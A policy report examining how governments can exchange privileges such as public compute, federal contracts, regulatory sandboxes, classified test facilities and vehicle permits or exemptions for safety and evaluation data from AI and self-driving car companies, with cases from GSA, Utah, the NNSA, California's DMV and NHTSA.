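Data on open models would be useful in fewer cases, since the government can test these models after release without a deal. A deal could still give it records of the training data and of failures during development. It could also give the government access before release, which matters because a developer can't recall an open model afterwards. Specialised biology models may be the best candidates for such a deal. A university group could build one with much less compute than a general-purpose model needs, and IFP itself thinks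 that models with dangerous biotechnology capabilities should be kept away from adversaries. It is therefore plausible for the government to trade public compute for data on small or specialised models, but not for data on the most capable ones.

### What federal buyers ask AI vendors to disclose

Government contracts differ from compute and land because no private seller offers a substitute. A developer that wants to sell to federal agencies has to accept federal terms, which already include some disclosure.

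The current rules began with concerns about political bias. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to National Law Review's *From Data Centers to Ideology* (2025). That December the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies in its memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

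Under the memorandum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, material to help users, and a way for users to give feedback. They must also ask for model, system or data cards, in which developers describe their own products. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists what these should include: a summary of the training process, known risks and how the developer has reduced them, and benchmark scores. Agencies may seek more information in some cases, but they should avoid requiring vendors to reveal model weights or other sensitive technical data, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often publish such cards anyway, so a vendor could probably satisfy much of the request with existing public documents.

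The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, went further with a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it published in March 2026 and revised after two rounds of comments. The final version became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the final version lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes it less truthful.

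The federal terms compare with the main kinds of evaluation data as follows.

| Kind of evaluation data | Closest federal purchasing term |
|---|---|
| Developer's own summary | Model cards with risks and benchmark scores (OMB) |
| Test methods | On request, methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" (GSA, final clause) |
| Access to query the model | Automated tests of the deployed system (GSA, final clause) |
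| Reduced-safeguard model | No refusals based on the vendor's own policies (GSA, March draft) |
| Internal records and incident reports | Seven-day notice of weakened safeguards (GSA, final clause) |

Of these, the seven-day notice comes closest to giving governments the internal information they lack. The vendor must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what negative effects it found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). But the deadline runs from the day the vendor identifies the problem, so a vendor that doesn't look for problems has nothing to report. The March draft's incident-reporting rule covered only information-security incidents, such as a leak of government data, so it would not normally have applied to a model that deceived its user.

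The right to run tests is also more limited than CAISI's access. Agencies run automated tests on the system "as deployed and configured" for their users, without experts spending weeks probing it for weaknesses. The draft's ban on refusals would have removed some of a product's filters, but it didn't require vendors to retrain the model, so the model would have kept any refusals it had learned in training. The ban was meant to let officials use the system for any lawful task, and better testing would have been a side effect.

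The clause also gives buyers a chance to test a new model before it replaces the old one. Vendors must make reasonable efforts to provide both models at once for 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Thirty days is longer than the week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the new model may already be on public sale by then, so this isn't necessarily testing before release.

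Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or an integrator (a company that builds other firms' models into its own product), which can't hand over test records it has never seen. If the model's developer decides to retire it, Zava notes, such a contractor only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. The clause also doesn't apply to models that a contractor only uses internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It therefore provides no information about the internal models that worry Stix and colleagues.

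The drafting history gives some idea of how much more a government could ask for. The March draft required vendors to provide tools for automated testing, but the final clause requires only their "best efforts" to do so. GSA also dropped a requirement that contractors disclose AI they use only internally, unless the contracting officer identifies it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had called on GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that even after the changes, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought some terms could keep technology companies out of the federal market. Companies have an interest in exaggerating this risk, but GSA evidently took their objections seriously.

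Some of the resistance comes from concern about how agencies might use the results. The clause allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worried that officials could use this vague phrase to exclude vendors whose content they dislike. A developer with the same worry would be reluctant to share any test results it didn't have to. Terms limited to measurable dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, would raise less suspicion.

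So far, vendors may have little to fear from breaking the rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Lawfare responded that the administration had not acted to impose them.

Agencies could get much closer to real evaluation data, without a new kind of contract, by considering only models whose developers have given CAISI a reduced-safeguard version and a fixed number of weeks to test it. The requirement would apply to the developer even when a reseller signs the contract, and specialists would do the testing. A developer with little interest in federal business could still decline.

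### Arbel's AI Safety Charter and tax credits

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that demonstrate leadership in safety. Members would get priority consideration for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government datasets for safety research. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as a sign that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers.

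Arbel also proposes two tax credits. One would go to developers that invest in safety research. It follows the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases that drug companies had neglected. AI developers already have plenty of money, as drug companies did, but Arbel argues that a credit can change how they spend the next dollar. To show why this is needed, Arbel writes that OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and gave it only 1% to 2%. The other credit would go to customers, who might get back 10% of what they spend on AI services with a safety certificate. Foreign developers that sell to Americans would want the certificate too.

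None of these rewards is explicitly a payment for evaluation data. But a company would need some evidence to join the charter or earn a certificate, and the government could ask for test results and access to the model.

Arbel claims that such measures have positive expected value "with little downside", because they are cheap, politically feasible and compatible with any later regulation. The argument for political feasibility is that rewards suit a deregulatory government better than mandates do. Executive Order 14141 gives some reason to doubt this. It offered companies land on terms they were free to refuse, but a deregulatory president revoked it. His stated objection was to other conditions in the order, so a simpler offer might have survived.

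The proposals vary a lot in cost. If American customers spent $10 billion a year on certified services, a 10% credit would cost the government $1 billion a year, about twelve times what CAISI is estimated to need. Much of that would go to customers who would have bought the services anyway. The credit would also make AI cheaper and increase sales, which would give developers more money to build more capable models. Priority for contracts would cost the government far less, but agencies may sometimes get a product that suits them less well.

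Arbel regards gaming as the most serious objection to the research credit. Safety and capabilities research overlap, and many safety benchmarks largely track a model's general ability, so a company could claim the credit for research it would have done anyway. Arbel answers that audits would help, and that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense. But a company doesn't need an elaborate scheme to label a project that serves both purposes as safety research. A modest credit makes this less tempting, but it also gives a research director less reason to move engineers to safety work.

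Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases were approved in the decades after the Orphan Drug Act passed, but Arbel does not estimate how many would have been without the Act's tax credit. It is also easier to check whether a drug treats a rare disease than whether a research project makes AI safer.

Certification could do more harm than just wasting a subsidy. Arbel wants certificates to cover properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Arbel accepts that nobody has a complete set of criteria yet, and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. In the meantime, the government would pay customers to rely on certificates that might be wrong. It might also find it awkward to publish evidence against a product it had certified.

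The proposals could also make later regulation harder, despite Arbel's claim that they "foreclose nothing". Simpler compliance for charter members means fewer checks on them. Companies that benefit from a tax credit will lobby to keep it. A government that has already given companies priority for contracts has less to offer when it wants their internal records.

Arbel's cheapest idea is a presidential medal for safety breakthroughs, which costs almost nothing and which only a government can grant. Perhaps three organisations a year would receive it, and they would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. Arbel adds that prestige can't easily be gamed, because a company can't consistently fake the results needed to top a public leaderboard. But that depends on who runs the tests, since results can change without any faking. OpenAI's o3, for example, did worse on virology questions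 once SecureBio chose the format.

The research credit arguably has the least downside, since its main risk is wasted money. But the credit alone does not give the government evaluation data, because a tax return shows what a company spent on research, not what it found. The government could make the credit conditional on filing the results with CAISI, including those of failed projects, which companies have little reason to publish.

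## Test sites, sandboxes and classified facilities as payment

Besides land and contracts, a government can offer a company a place to test its technology, such as a test track, a market with some rules suspended, or a facility cleared for state secrets. These places seem well suited to a trade for data because companies produce data whenever they test. The US Department of Transportation tried such a trade with self-driving cars in 2016 and later reported that it had received no data.

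### The automated vehicle proving grounds

In November 2016, Anthony Foxx, the outgoing transportation secretary, invited test tracks, cities, highway corridors and campuses to apply to become official proving grounds for automated vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) set out the terms. Each site had to appoint a safety officer and commit to sharing its approaches to safety, along with "non-proprietary/non-confidential safety data" from its testing. In return, it would receive a federal designation and join a "Community of Practice", whose members would exchange advice on safe testing. The designation came with no funding. Applicants had less than four weeks to submit a proposal of up to 15 pages.

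The department received 64 applications. Foxx designated ten sites on 19 January 2017, his last full day in office. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Key Trends and Partnerships in USDOT AV Proving Grounds* (2017) described a mix of familiar names in the field, such as Pittsburgh, and newer entrants, such as Iowa City. Half the sites were in states with no policy on self-driving cars.

The next administration told Congress in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds* that none of the ten sites had signed the data-sharing agreement, or any other agreement with the department, and none had shared test data or best practices. The department had directed no federal activities, benefits or support to the sites, and said it "cannot justify why some of these sites were chosen over others". In October 2018 it stopped recognising the designations, saying it had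 no need "to pick winners and losers", as quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *DOT Releases Version 3.0 of Autonomous Vehicle Guidance*.

The designation was worth little to the sites that held it. Schmidt (2018), in *Corridor's autonomous car research 'very competitive'*, asked people at the Iowa site what losing it would mean. Tom Banta, of the local development group, said the designation had raised awareness and helped start conversations with some companies. The director of the University of Iowa's driving simulator expected no impact from losing it. Companies were already testing in many other states, so sites didn't need the designation to attract them, and a threat to remove it would have put little pressure on them.

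Foxx's request for data was also limited. It excluded proprietary and confidential information, which for a self-driving company could easily include the most useful records, such as what the sensors missed or how often a human driver had to take over. The sites also didn't control much of this data. Uber and Delphi were testing in Pittsburgh, and Honda was a partner of a site in California, but Foxx had invited applications from the sites, not from the companies that used them. A track owner can promise little beyond its own records. A cloud company that rents computers to an AI developer has the same limitation, as does a reseller that sells the developer's model to a federal agency.

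Foxx made the awards before anyone had signed the data-sharing agreement, which was probably the easiest mistake to avoid. All ten sites kept their designation for about 20 months without signing anything. If the designation had taken effect only on signature, the department would have learned within weeks which sites were willing to share data, and could have offered the others' places to some of the 54 remaining applicants.

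No statute authorised the program, so Foxx's successor could abandon it without asking Congress. This was more likely because Foxx announced the sites one day before a president from the other party took office. Biden similarly signed Executive Order 14141 with less than a week left in office. Signed agreements might have outlasted the change of administration, but officials would still have had to collect and use the data, and the new leadership had no interest in the program.

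The department that wrote the report to Congress opposed the program, but its statement that none of the ten sites had signed or shared anything is probably true, because the sites could have contradicted it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Under Secretary Highlights DOT's Work in Automated Vehicles at GHSA Annual Meeting* (2018) also noted how little public information there was about the program. However, both sides had to sign an agreement, and the department didn't describe any attempt to get the sites' signatures. The evidence shows that the program produced nothing, but not that the sites would have refused if the department had pressed them.

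The department's later remark about the choice of sites is partly a criticism of a decision made by previous officials. Still, the original announcement (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2017) gave only broad criteria and didn't explain why each site was chosen. The department also argued that the private sector was spending tens of billions of dollars on the technology and needed no federal encouragement. That is a political judgment, but if it was right, Foxx had little to trade.

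The new leadership did want data. A department official told Schmidt that the department hoped to offer $60 million in grants for vehicle demonstrations, with a focus on safety and data sharing. It evidently thought money would work better than a label. A later federal program, since withdrawn, would have offered exemptions from vehicle safety rules, another privilege that companies want more than a label.

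### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox temporarily relaxes rules for a company, under supervision and usually with reporting duties. The idea dates from 2016, when Britain used it for financial technology, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament. A sandbox can be a much more valuable privilege than a designation, because it lets the company do something that would otherwise be illegal.

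Utah runs the most active American regulatory sandbox for AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements that waive or soften a state rule for one product from one company. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) limits an agreement to 12 months, with two possible extensions, and lets the office end it at any time for any reason. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign. Companies can receive exemptions, caps on penalties, or time to correct a violation before a penalty applies. They remain subject to every rule the agreement doesn't mention, and patients can still sue them.

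In return, companies supply a lot of evaluation data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* and *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the schedule for health products.

| When | What the company supplies |
|---|---|
| Before signing | A proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, a demonstration or a version for officials to attack, and its own red-teaming test cases if the product uses generative AI |
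| Every month | Performance, safety measures and adverse events |
| Every quarter | Further data and a public report, including how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI |
| By the end of month 11 | A report on safety, benefits and lessons learned |
| Within 24 hours | Critical failures, data breaches and severe adverse events (in pilots where the AI diagnoses and treats) |

Utah avoided most of the proving grounds' faults. A statute authorises the scheme and requires regular audits, and the company that holds the data signs the agreement before it receives the privilege.

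At least seven companies have joined: ElizaChat (mental health support), Dentacor (dental care), Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI (prescription refills), Nolla Health (acne) and Expect Fitness (physical therapy). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new approvals in October 2026. The office had about 40 further proposals to evaluate when it presented the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* to the state's medical board, so companies evidently think the privilege is worth applying for.

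The Doctronic pilot best shows what the state has learned. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, and in the first phase a physician checks every renewal. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its findings in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office knew of no serious safety incidents. Where the physicians and the system disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. The office later told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious.

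The office changed the terms during the pilot. It removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the approved list. It also raised the requirement for moving to the second phase, where the AI can send refills straight to a pharmacist. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, and now needs 250 in each group of medicines.

Even so, 250 cases can reveal only fairly common problems. If none goes seriously wrong, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. Legion Health must pass a further 1,000 cases, which a doctor reviews afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If none of those goes seriously wrong, the limit would fall to about 0.3%. That rate might be acceptable for acne cream, but it is high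 for a drug that can kill a patient if prescribed by mistake.

The office and Doctronic also agreed to collect less data at first than the contract envisaged, starting with core safety measures and leaving the effects on costs and public health for later. As a result, the office had no robust evidence of benefits in the spring of 2026. The delay may have been sensible for a new product, but it shows how reporting terms can loosen once a pilot is under way and both sides want it to continue.

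In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had heard of the agreement only after the system was live, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that each refill is a clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every decision and the company was reporting monthly. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

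A state can also relax only its own rules. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, and the pilots can go ahead partly because the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene. If the agency changed its position, Utah's privilege would lose most of its value.

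The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires each member state to set up or join at least one sandbox, though companies take part voluntarily. The original deadline for member states was 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026, meant to simplify the Act, postponed it to 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744.

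European sandboxes relax rules less than Utah's does. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the EU AI Act, but people disagree about how far a sandbox can suspend the rules. The main benefit is advice on how to comply.

Spain is the first member state to have finished a sandbox. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The programme had attracted 44 applications, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service. Participants received training on the law, analysed and adapted their systems, and then had their compliance checked. Eleven systems had completed the process by June 2026.

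The ministry presented a set of technical guides to the Act's high-risk requirements as the main result. The guides should help other companies, and officials presumably learned which requirements are hard to follow. But much of the information went from the government to the companies, and the guides cover compliance, not how particular systems fail. Spain gained a useful understanding of its own rules, but not the data that governments lack about advanced models.

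With up to 27 national sandboxes, companies may also be able to choose the less strict ones. Ahern (2025) calls this "sandbox arbitrage", and Marcelin also warns of it. A government that asks for more data than its neighbours would then attract fewer companies. The EU's AI Office can now run its own sandbox, which might help, but small and medium-sized firms have priority there, and the most capable models come from large firms.

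The leading developers are not on Utah's list either. How much a sandbox helps a company depends on how much the suspended rule restricts it, and few rules in the United States stop a company from training or releasing a general-purpose model. The Utah office similarly attributes the number of health pilots to medicine being among the most heavily regulated activities in the state. A leading developer that wanted its chatbot to prescribe drugs would have more reason to join, and a state could then ask for the underlying model's test results as well as statistics about refills.

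### Classified facilities

A tester needs to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build one. Private companies can't get that knowledge simply by hiring experts, because much of it is classified. A government can offer a secure facility, staff with clearances, and test questions that it would never write down outside such a facility.

The best-documented case is the work behind Anthropic's classifier for nuclear conversations. Starting in April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

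After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, but neither side could easily check it, because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore ran hundreds of invented prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels.

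The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Harmless conversations matter much more in ordinary use, and the classifier wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. Anthropic cleared these by looking at several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

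The arrangement benefited both the developer and the government. Anthropic got a safeguard it couldn't have built alone. It may also have gained commercially, since it was competing for government work and had just made Claude available to American intelligence agencies through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. The NNSA, whose job includes preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, learned what a leading model would reveal about those weapons.

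It is less clear that this was an exchange. A model can't be tested without access to it, so access was more a practical necessity than something officials demanded in return. The NNSA could, however, give the list of warning signs to a developer that had never opened its model to anyone. If it shared the list only with developers that had opened their models, the list would be a privilege. But Anthropic's plan to share its approach with other developers would weaken any such condition.

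The government's monopoly is weaker outside the nuclear field. SecureBio wrote a demanding virology test without a classified laboratory, and private firms employ many skilled hackers. Where secret knowledge of adversaries would still help, developers can already get classified testing through CAISI's agreements. The classified hacking test under the June 2026 executive order may be an exception, because a developer can't run it in-house. An early result would help a company plan a release, so the government could trade one for internal records, though the company would need that help only because the government had created the test.

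As with security help, a government could reserve only extras, such as earlier testing slots, staff clearances or longer briefings on the results, for companies that share more. If the NNSA found that a model gave usable advice on building a bomb, it would have to tell the developer, regardless of what the developer had shared.

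## Permits and exemptions as payment

A company needs a state permit to run self-driving cars on California's roads, and it must report on its cars to keep the permit. This gives California much more to bargain with than Foxx had with his proving grounds. The federal government has less to offer, because most self-driving cars need no federal approval. But it can exempt unusual vehicles from its safety standards, and in January 2025 it proposed a program that would grant exemptions in return for safety data. It withdrew the proposal 17 months later.

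### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. Six companies had received a driverless testing permit, and three had received a permit to deploy cars with no human driver. Robotaxi operators must also satisfy the state's utilities commission.

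California's reporting terms are an exchange for a newcomer, because a company that dislikes them can test in Arizona or Texas instead. For a company already operating in California, they are closer to a threat. Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying more than a million passengers a month in the state by September 2025, so it could hardly have left when the DMV tightened the terms in April 2026.

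### What disengagement counts measure

From 2014 until 2026, the best-known data that companies supplied was an annual count of disengagements, which happen when the self-driving system fails and switches off or when a test driver takes control for safety. The last reports cover about 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, used these reports to compare three companies.

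| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog argued that Nuro, which supplies technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, wasn't ready for passengers. The measure it used would also make Zoox's cars three times as good as Waymo's, which is hard to believe based on 20 events. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

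The count includes precautionary takeovers, so a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble looks worse than one that tells them to wait, although waiting is more dangerous. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will also look better than one that tests in central San Francisco. Nearly half of the 9 million miles were driven with no test driver on board to take over as a precaution.

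The reports also left out simulations, private tracks, other states and everything companies did under deployment permits. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but it had to count disengagements only during testing, so the state had less information about the deployed cars, which carried the most passengers.

The California DMV eventually dropped the disengagement counts because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (*Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). That seems slightly too harsh. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and a regulator would want to know why, even if the reason was only that Nuro had moved to harder streets. But the regulator couldn't learn the reason from the count alone.

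### California's 2026 rules

The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report under new rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. Monthly reports began in August, and the first quarterly reports were due by the end of September.

| Report | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within five days, then updates and monthly reports | Same |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
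| System failures | Monthly, if there is a test driver | Quarterly, mainly for cars with a human on standby |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required |

An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when a person drives or retrieves the car. Companies must report how long each one lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. Many of these stops might not count as immobilizations under the new definition, because the cars eventually finished their trips, according to the Assembly's paper.

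The system-failure report is narrower than the disengagement count it replaced. Companies must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. This excludes precautionary takeovers, as some commenters had asked, but it may also exclude some useful cases. If a car misjudges a cyclist's speed while all of its parts are working normally, the company has to decide whether that was a malfunction, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it wasn't.

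The most demanding new requirement is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to help evaluate it. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary safety self-assessments that the federal government has encouraged for nearly a decade, which companies have tended to fill with high-level descriptions of their products. California can expect more because it won't issue a permit without a sufficient safety case. It did loosen the requirement during drafting, so companies have to describe how their evidence supports the safety case but don't have to submit all of it.

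Companies now have to earn their permits in stages, under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test a car for 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. The state therefore sees data from each stage before it grants the next permit, whereas Foxx awarded his designations up front.

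The DMV can now also restrict a company's permit without suspending or revoking it, by limiting the company's fleet, area or hours of operation. The company can ask the DMV to lift the limits by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it did this to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, the latter after claims that it had misrepresented a crash. A regulator is more likely to impose a modest penalty than one that shuts down a business, so companies now have more reason to take the reporting terms seriously.

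### AV STEP

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. None of the standards specifically covers self-driving software, so a company can add it to an ordinary car and generally operate the car without NHTSA's permission. But a car with no steering wheel or pedals doesn't meet several standards that assume a human driver, so it needs an exemption.

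On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program for both kinds of vehicle, the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP (ADS stands for automated driving system). Step 1 would cover vehicles that relied on trained staff to take over when necessary, and Step 2 would cover vehicles that didn't. A company could start at either step, but its vehicles couldn't carry members of the public while relying on such staff.

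AV STEP would have offered two exemptions. One would have waived federal standards for vehicles in research, demonstrations and similar projects, including some commercial service. The other would have let companies add self-driving equipment to a certified car even if the car then no longer met those standards. Companies whose vehicles already met the standards needed neither exemption. NHTSA hoped they would join to win public trust, or because insurers, state regulators or business partners valued federal oversight. It also thought competition would bring in more companies once a few had joined.

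Each applicant would have to pay an independent assessor to examine its safety case and its conformance with industry standards. Based on NHTSA's figures, a full assessment would cost about $800,000. Admission would mean that the company had followed well-documented engineering processes and had the resources to deal with safety problems, but not that NHTSA considered its vehicles safe, because no existing test could establish this. A letter to each participant would state where it could operate, for how long and with how many vehicles, and NHTSA could raise the number of vehicles later.

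Participants would then report every quarter, after certain events, and whenever they made significant changes. They would have to report crashes even if a human was driving, send video of the worst ones, and report traffic offences. NHTSA estimated the yearly cost per participant.

| Duty | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quarterly reports | $57,492 | $57,492 |
| Quarterly measures tailored to the company | $14,496 | $57,788 |
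| Reports of traffic offences | $30,050 | $30,050 |
| Reports of changes, some with a new assessment | $70,575 | $70,575 |
| Requests to change the terms | $17,879 | $17,879 |
| Total | $190,492 | $233,784 |

NHTSA planned to publish much of this information, along with a list of applicants and participants and details of each operation. It expected an average of 17 participants over the first seven years. Running the program would have cost the agency about $1.1 million a year, including roughly $35,000 per participant to read and follow up on the reports. This is low compared with CAISI's budget, partly because NHTSA left the most expensive technical work to assessors whom the companies would pay.

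The agency had considered a lighter version of the program for vehicles that didn't need an exemption, with limited reporting and no technical review. It rejected this because the public might see membership as a sign of safety and companies might choose the lighter version over the full program.

### Why NHTSA withdrew the proposal

NHTSA withdrew AV STEP on 26 June 2026. The agency had wanted to oversee "a substantial volume" of self-driving operations, but industry comments suggested that participation would be low, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessments and how the program should fit with state rules.

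The clearest objection came from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States. It thought most companies would probably find the reporting more trouble than membership was worth. Under the proposal, a participant might have had to report within five days every time a car exceeded the speed limit, even if nobody issued a ticket. The Alliance also wanted NHTSA to treat sensor details as confidential. It doubted that independent assessors could do the job, and preferred that companies certify their own safety cases.

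That last request would have removed much of the program's value to the government, which would again have had to rely on companies' descriptions of themselves. Some other complaints were more reasonable. A count of sudden movements, for instance, doesn't show whether a car braked badly or avoided a child. The Alliance also pointed out that AV STEP effectively excluded privately owned cars, because a participating company had to keep control of how its vehicles operated.

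Some safety advocates thought NHTSA's proposal was too weak, even though industry found it too demanding. The National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory because it thought companies should not run "unproven" technology on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable.

The direct costs don't seem large enough to explain industry's reluctance. A Step 2 participant would have spent about $1 million in its first year, including the assessment, which is little for a company with a large robotaxi fleet. NHTSA may have underestimated the costs, and companies had an interest in exaggerating them. The program also exposed participants to publicity and closer scrutiny, and it gave companies with ordinary cars very little in return.

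### The participation condition

These considerations can be put into a simple rule. A company joins an exchange only if

V > C + L

where V is the value of the privilege over the next best route to the same thing, C is the cost of gathering and supplying the data, and L is the expected loss from leaks or from enforcement that the data leads to.

In an invented example, a robotaxi company would earn $12 million from an exemption it cannot get any other way, so V is $12 million. Supplying the data costs $2 million, so C is $2 million. The data also has a 5% chance of leading to a $60 million loss, perhaps because a rival copies the design or a regulator orders a recall, so L is $3 million. C + L is $5 million, so the company's expected gain from joining is $7 million.

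Suppose the government opens another exemption route with fewer demands, worth $10 million to the company after costs. The original exemption still brings in $12 million, but the company can get $10 million of that elsewhere, so V falls to $2 million. Because this is less than C + L, the company takes the easier route. The government couldn't get the company back just by making the reports free to prepare, because L alone is $3 million. It would have to protect the data better, promise not to use some of it for enforcement, offer a larger privilege, or close the easier route.

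Real companies can't calculate L this precisely. A company with something to hide will also have a larger L than its competitors, so the companies the government most needs to hear from may be the first to stay out. NHTSA's rejected lighter version would have reduced C and probably L, but brought in less data.

A company with ordinary cars could keep driving them without joining AV STEP, so V was only the value of a better reputation and perhaps of easier dealings with states and insurers. The Alliance asked for a much bigger benefit, an exemption for participants from state and local rules on self-driving cars. This could have made V very large for companies facing California's requirements, but it would have replaced rules that bind every company in a state with a voluntary program.

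### Whether easier exemptions undercut AV STEP

Companies that needed an exemption had few good options in January 2025. General exemptions, which allow commercial use, were slow, and NHTSA had received fewer than five requests for self-driving vehicles and granted one. Special exemptions for research and demonstrations were quicker, but they covered only imported vehicles and suited small projects, since staff sometimes reviewed a route turn by turn. AV STEP would have given American companies building cars without steering wheels a new way to get an exemption.

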